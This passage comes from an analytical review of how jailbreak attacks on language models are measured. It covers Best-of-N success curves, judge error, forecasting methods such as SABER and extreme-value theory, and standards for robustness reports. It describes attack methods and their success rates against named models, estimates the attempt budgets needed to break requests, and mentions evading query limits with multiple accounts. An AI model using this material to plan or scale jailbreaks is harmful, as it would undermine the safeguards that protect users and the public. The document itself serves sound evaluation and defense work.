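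If every request had the same p, a p of 0.56% would produce an 89% success rate in 392 attempts. The published figures therefore can't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate texts it produced.

They also reran the sampling attack on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per setting. Most settings succeeded on about 20% of requests at the first attempt, below GCG's 31%, although the experiments differ. Settings with more randomness succeeded much more often over 49 attempts, even when their first-attempt rate was no higher. The added randomness lowered p for many requests but left fewer with a p near zero, and the second effect matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly.

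Even plain requests can often succeed with enough attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study that allowed a similar number of attempts but used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. That earlier study's baseline for plain requests was 31% with only one attempt.

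#### Requests and judges

The earlier study also shows how a poor set of requests can mislead. Its 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. If a model answers such requests, its curve will be high from the first attempt, whatever its safety training.

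Using the same judge for both sides of a comparison doesn't guarantee fairness either. For a single attempt, the expected measured rate is

TPR × S + FPR × (1 − S)

where S is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In one of their examples, two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second.

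With many attempts, much smaller differences in the judge's false-positive rate matter. If the rate is 0.01% for one model and 0.1% for another, the difference would hardly affect a single-attempt test. After 1,000 attempts, the judge would have wrongly counted 10% of the first model's unbreakable requests as broken and 63% of the second's.

### Comparing text, images and audio

The Best-of-N experiments meet some of these conditions. Hughes and colleagues used the same requests, AI judge and definition of success for text, images and audio, and the results for all three can be compared at 7,200 attempts.

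The main difficulty is that the attacks differ, and there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a misspelled word with that of an unusual font.

To compare the shapes of the curves, researchers could adjust each attack until the median p was the same for every type of input, much as Biroli did across models. Any remaining difference between the curves would come from how p varies between requests. This would help test whether text, images and audio share an exponent, though it would no longer show which input is easiest to attack.

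Judging also differed slightly between types of input. The automatic filters looked for different phrases depending on the type, and the audio experiments capped answers at 200 tokens. Since each run stopped at its first flag, a type of input that produced more false flags would also lose more genuine successes. For a request with a p of 0.01%, the first flag would be genuine 91% of the time if the false-positive rate were 0.001%, but only 50% if it were 0.01%. The share of flags that reviewers rejected for each type of input would show how large this effect was.

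Comparisons between studies are weaker still. For audio, Peng and colleagues reported 54% success with up to 600 attempts per request. Feng, Liang and colleagues reported 46% with at most 20 attempts, on different requests and mostly different models, so their attack may well be the stronger one despite its lower figure.

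## Predicting success at large budgets and reporting robustness

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so developers would like to predict ASR@N from a much smaller test. One attempt per request isn't enough, because it measures the average of p over all requests, whereas success at large budgets depends mainly on how many requests have a p near zero.

### Rankings that change with the budget

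Two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini show the problem. By the fifteenth attempt, random text changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that weakens refusals. The table compares the measured success rates that Feng and colleagues published with the rates implied by the Beta distributions they fitted to each attack.

| Budget (N) | ADV-LLM, from the fit | ADV-LLM, measured | Random changes, from the fit | Random changes, measured |
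|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | – | 15% | – |
| 15 | 52% | – | 56% | – |
| 100 | 65% | – | 77% | – |
| 200 | 68% | 67% | 82% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 75% | 90% | 93% |

For ADV-LLM, both Beta parameters are below 1 (α = 0.16, β = 0.44), so p tends to be either very high or very low. The attack succeeds on some requests almost at once and makes slow progress on the rest. The random changes are less likely to work on a typical attempt, but they leave fewer requests with p near zero.

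Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Against Vicuna-7B, an old open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, while one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could make up to 25 attempts, spread over five separate searches, and the fictional-scenario attack made only one. When each could make up to five attempts, the fictional-scenario attack succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

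### Extending the observed curve

The simplest forecast uses each request's observed share of successful attempts as its success probability p, then calculates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. This naive method treats every request without a success as unbreakable. After 100 attempts, a request with any success has an estimated p of 1% or more, which implies at least a 99.996% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. The naive forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the share of requests broken within the first 100.

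Hughes and colleagues fitted a line on logarithmic axes, which allows predicted success to keep rising with more attempts, but their forecasts were still off by a few percentage points on average.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such lines can give wrong predictions. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, and their noise varies with N, but ordinary regression assumes that they are independent and equally noisy. Also, a power law may appear only at budgets larger than the test allows.

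For example, suppose the failure rate after N attempts is 0.9N^(−0.5) + 0.1N^(−0.1). The rate is 36% after 10 attempts and 15% after 100. A straight line through those points on a log-log plot predicts 2.7% after 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 4.9%, because the second term falls more slowly and makes up most of the total at large budgets.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested line fitting and got very poor forecasts, some above 100%. But the regression they describe treats the success rate itself as a power law in N, whereas the formula Hughes and colleagues fitted can't exceed 100%. The poor forecasts therefore don't show how well that formula would have done.

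### Fitting the distribution of p

A forecaster can instead estimate how p varies between requests and calculate ASR@N from that. But again, a small test can't measure a very small p.

Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with this by grouping requests into ranges of p. They don't know the exact p of a request with no successes, but they can count such requests, so they choose a distribution that puts about the right share of requests in the lowest range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of line fitting. It needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than line fitting for the same accuracy.

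That test was favourable because the synthetic data was designed to follow a power law. On the real jailbreak data, Schaeffer and colleagues only checked that the two methods roughly agreed when given all the attempts. When Kazdan and colleagues tried the method on small samples of real data, it consistently underestimated success at large budgets. They also tried it on 64 simulated problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, using four attempts per problem on average. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were typically off by 17 percentage points, because it put too much weight on very hard problems.

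Their alternative fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each request, using the values of α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that p is small, but not that it is zero. In the same simulation, the typical error was 0.4 points.

#### Where to spend the attempts

Kazdan and colleagues also propose dividing attempts unevenly, by always making the next attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far. Once a request has succeeded several times, more attempts on it add little to a forecast for a large number of attempts, N. Their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most attempts to requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is 1/(2N), or 0.05% if the target is 1,000 attempts.

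Their full method gave the closest forecasts on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data, for budgets from 10 to 1,000. They say they couldn't easily isolate how much of this came from the uneven allocation. The jailbreak results are less certain than the others because the analysis assumes 10,000 recorded outcomes per request, but Hughes and colleagues stopped each run at its first success.

Feng and colleagues instead recommend testing many requests a moderate number of times. In their simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the best estimate of α. This makes sense if p follows a Beta distribution, since α then describes both the tail and the rest of the distribution. However, checking whether the tail has that shape requires many attempts on the hardest requests.

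### SABER

SABER, the method proposed by Feng and colleagues, also fits a Beta distribution to the counts. Its best-performing version then uses only α from the fit, and takes the height of the curve from the success rate measured at the test budget, n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

They call this version *anchored*. Even if p doesn't quite follow a Beta distribution, the forecast starts from the measured value.

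Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 HarmBench requests with three attackers: random text changes, ADV-LLM, and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to devise varied attacks. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The HarmBench classifier and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, so in some tests GPT-4.1-mini graded its own. For each of the 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then drew 100 of them at random and tried to predict ASR@1,000 from those.

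The anchored forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method, which is easy to beat because it predicts almost no rise. The anchored forecasts also did better in most cases than a line fitted to the curve. With only 50 attempts per request, the anchored forecasts' average error was 2.3 points.

#### Working out a forecast

For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, graded by the HarmBench classifier, the naive forecast for 1,000 attempts was 77.2%, so the success rate at 100 attempts was also roughly 77.2% and the failure rate roughly 22.8%. With a fitted α of 0.37, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the failure rate by (1/10)^0.37, or 0.43, which brings it to 9.7%. The power-law forecast is therefore 90.3%.

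The measured rate was 92.6%. The forecasts that Feng and colleagues made from samples of 100 attempts averaged 89.4%.

The formula can also be turned round to ask how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a success rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

For 95% success in the same example, the failure rate has to fall from 22.8% to 5%, a factor of 4.55. Raising 4.55 to the power 1/0.37 gives about 60, so the attacker needs about 60 times as many attempts, or about 6,000 per request.

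This budget estimate is much less reliable than the forecast for 1,000 attempts. If α were 0.33 instead of 0.37, the forecast would fall by only one percentage point, but the required budget would rise to about 9,900 attempts.

A smaller α means that success rises more slowly, so reaching a given rate takes more attempts. (The paper's prose describes this effect backwards.) For ADV-LLM, with an α of 0.16 and a success rate of 63.4% at 100 attempts, the formula gives about 25 million attempts to reach 95%. That is too far beyond the data to take literally, but it suggests that the attack alone would be a poor way to reach that rate.

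Feng and colleagues checked three such predictions, each made from 200 attempts per request. The predicted budgets for 95% success were 466, 382 and 197, and the true budgets were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but none required extrapolating by as much as a factor of three.

#### How far to trust it

SABER's errors tend to make models look safer than they are. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% success when the true rate was 88.6%. This 6-point error overstates the share of unbroken requests by about half.

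The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Where it fit poorly, unusually many requests had a p close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension that gives the curve a ceiling, but 100 attempts per request give little evidence of whether one exists. Their main test also stopped at 1,000 attempts. In Biroli's tests, which ran to 10,000, a different curve did better than the Beta.

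They also provide a confidence interval based on the uncertainty in α, but it treats the success rate at the test budget as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a wider population, a 77% success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, before accounting for any uncertainty about α or the shape of the distribution.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict how dangerous the worst of a model's user queries will be, where a query's danger is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. A model that passes a test with 1,000 different queries may later receive millions from its users.

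A forecast of ASR@N depends on the smallest values of p, which slow down a Best-of-N attacker. The worst-query forecast depends on the largest p among many differently worded queries, because one easy query is enough for the attacker to succeed, however hard the others are.

Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar rare events. They define Q(n) as the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and assume that for large n

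−log Q(n) = Cn^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. This looks like the Best-of-N formula, but n counts different queries and Q(n) is the probability for a single one of them.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01% of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. If Q is this probability threshold, −log Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold steps at the same factor bring it to 3.9, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

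One study tested whether small samples can predict jailbreak success at larger budgets. It used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 substances. The targets included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. The study used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the success probability of the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases.

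Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each of many queries once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce a harmful answer. A provider worried about any failure across its traffic needs this figure, while ASR@N is more relevant to an attacker who wants the answer to a particular request.

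### What zero successes can show

Suppose 200 independent attempts on a request all fail. The largest per-attempt success probability p compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, which gives 1.5%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/n for n attempts, because −log 0.05 is about 3. The rule is familiar in medicine, where a small trial may find no cases of a rare side effect. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that this doesn't show the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

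If a request's chance of success per attempt, p, is 1.5%, an attacker is practically certain to succeed within 10,000 attempts. If p is 0.05%, the chance is still 99%, but a 200-attempt test would produce no successes nine times out of ten.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a tester needs n failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and (1 − p)^N = 0.95. Then n/N = log 0.05/log 0.95, or about 58, so for an attacker with 10,000 attempts the tester needs about 584,000 failures on one request. If the tester makes only N attempts and they all fail, the attacker could still have up to a 95% chance of success.

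A few unbroken requests in a larger set are even weaker evidence. If each of the 159 requests had a p of 1.5%, about eight would remain unbroken after 200 attempts by chance.

Trying many requests once each measures their average p, but not how p varies between them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if none of 520 prompts succeeds, the average p could still be as high as 0.57%. With that average, ASR@1,000 would be 99.7% if every request had the same p, but only 0.57% if one request in 174 always succeeded and the rest never did.

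Similar prompts weaken the evidence further, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

Developers may be able to measure a very small p with fewer attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes using importance sampling to do this. The researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, then reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give such answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers can't use it.

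### What a robustness report should contain

The most useful thing a tester can publish is the number of successes and attempts for each request. If a request has s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success within N attempts, for any N up to n, is

1 − C(n − s, N)/C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve, and other researchers can use the same counts to try their own forecasts. To collect them, testers have to continue after the first success.

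A robustness report should show the success rate at several attempt budgets and mark which rates are measured and which are forecast. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such a curve, along with results for unaltered requests at the same budget. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from altering the request and how much from repeating it.

Robustness reports should list unbroken requests separately, with the number of attempts made on each and the resulting upper limit on p. This limit is much lower after 20,000 failed attempts than after 20.

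Reports often omit even basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out how often an individual answer was harmful.

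Error bars should reflect the choice of requests as well as chance variation between attempts. Small differences between models are especially hard to establish. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers should also report how many responses were distinct, since *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a faulty test in which 100 supposed attempts were one attempt repeated.

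The cost per success shows whether an attack is practical. In the 2024 text attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cost about 97 times as much but less than doubled the success rate, so the average cost per success rose about fiftyfold. Cost is also a fairer basis for comparing different attacks than the number of attempts.

Judge error can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96%, the highest of eight attacks, under a keyword check that looked for refusals, but 2.7%, the lowest, under an AI judge that assessed the content. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A report should therefore give the judge's error rates on a sample checked by people, including responses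 to requests that succeeded only after many attempts.

Text, images and audio need separate curves, because an attacker can choose whichever type of input is weakest. Testers who use the same requests for all three should also report how many succeed in at least one. For GPT-4o at 7,200 attempts, this combined rate could be from 87%, the rate for text alone, to 100%, depending on how many of the requests that failed as text succeeded as images or audio.

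### Attackers who adapt

Forecasts from random sampling may understate the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures. Feng and colleagues, Kazdan and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues all assume that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. The *BrowseSafe++* results suggest that this learning can matter a great deal.

A measured curve gives a minimum for a skilled attacker's success rate, because a skilled attacker can always fall back on random sampling. The extrapolated part doesn't give a reliable minimum, since the curve might level off. Developers who expect skilled attackers should also test with adaptive attackers and keep those results separate from the forecasts.

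Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous response, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, another person or a fresh copy of the automated attacker has to start again with no knowledge of the first. The horizontal axis of the curve would then show the number of independent trials.

A few campaigns can provide strong evidence if they succeed much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A single failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe to one ninth of what they were. A simple benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a success to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure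 would reveal little. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model that they know to be vulnerable, but the rate against safe models is harder to measure.

### Query limits

The opposite objection is that nobody will get 10,000 attempts, because providers limit queries and suspend suspicious accounts. Where such limits work, the success rate at 10,000 attempts exaggerates the danger. This is a good reason to publish the whole curve, so that a provider that reliably stops attackers after 100 attempts can read off the rate at 100.

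Forecasts can also help set the limit. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% on a request where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p), a provider would have to stop the attacker after 51 attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method for estimating, for each prompt, how many answers a model can give before an unsafe one is likely, and suggests using these estimates to set usage limits.

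But an attacker may get around limits on attempts by using many accounts. Developers can't limit attempts on open-weight models after release, so large budgets are realistic for those models.
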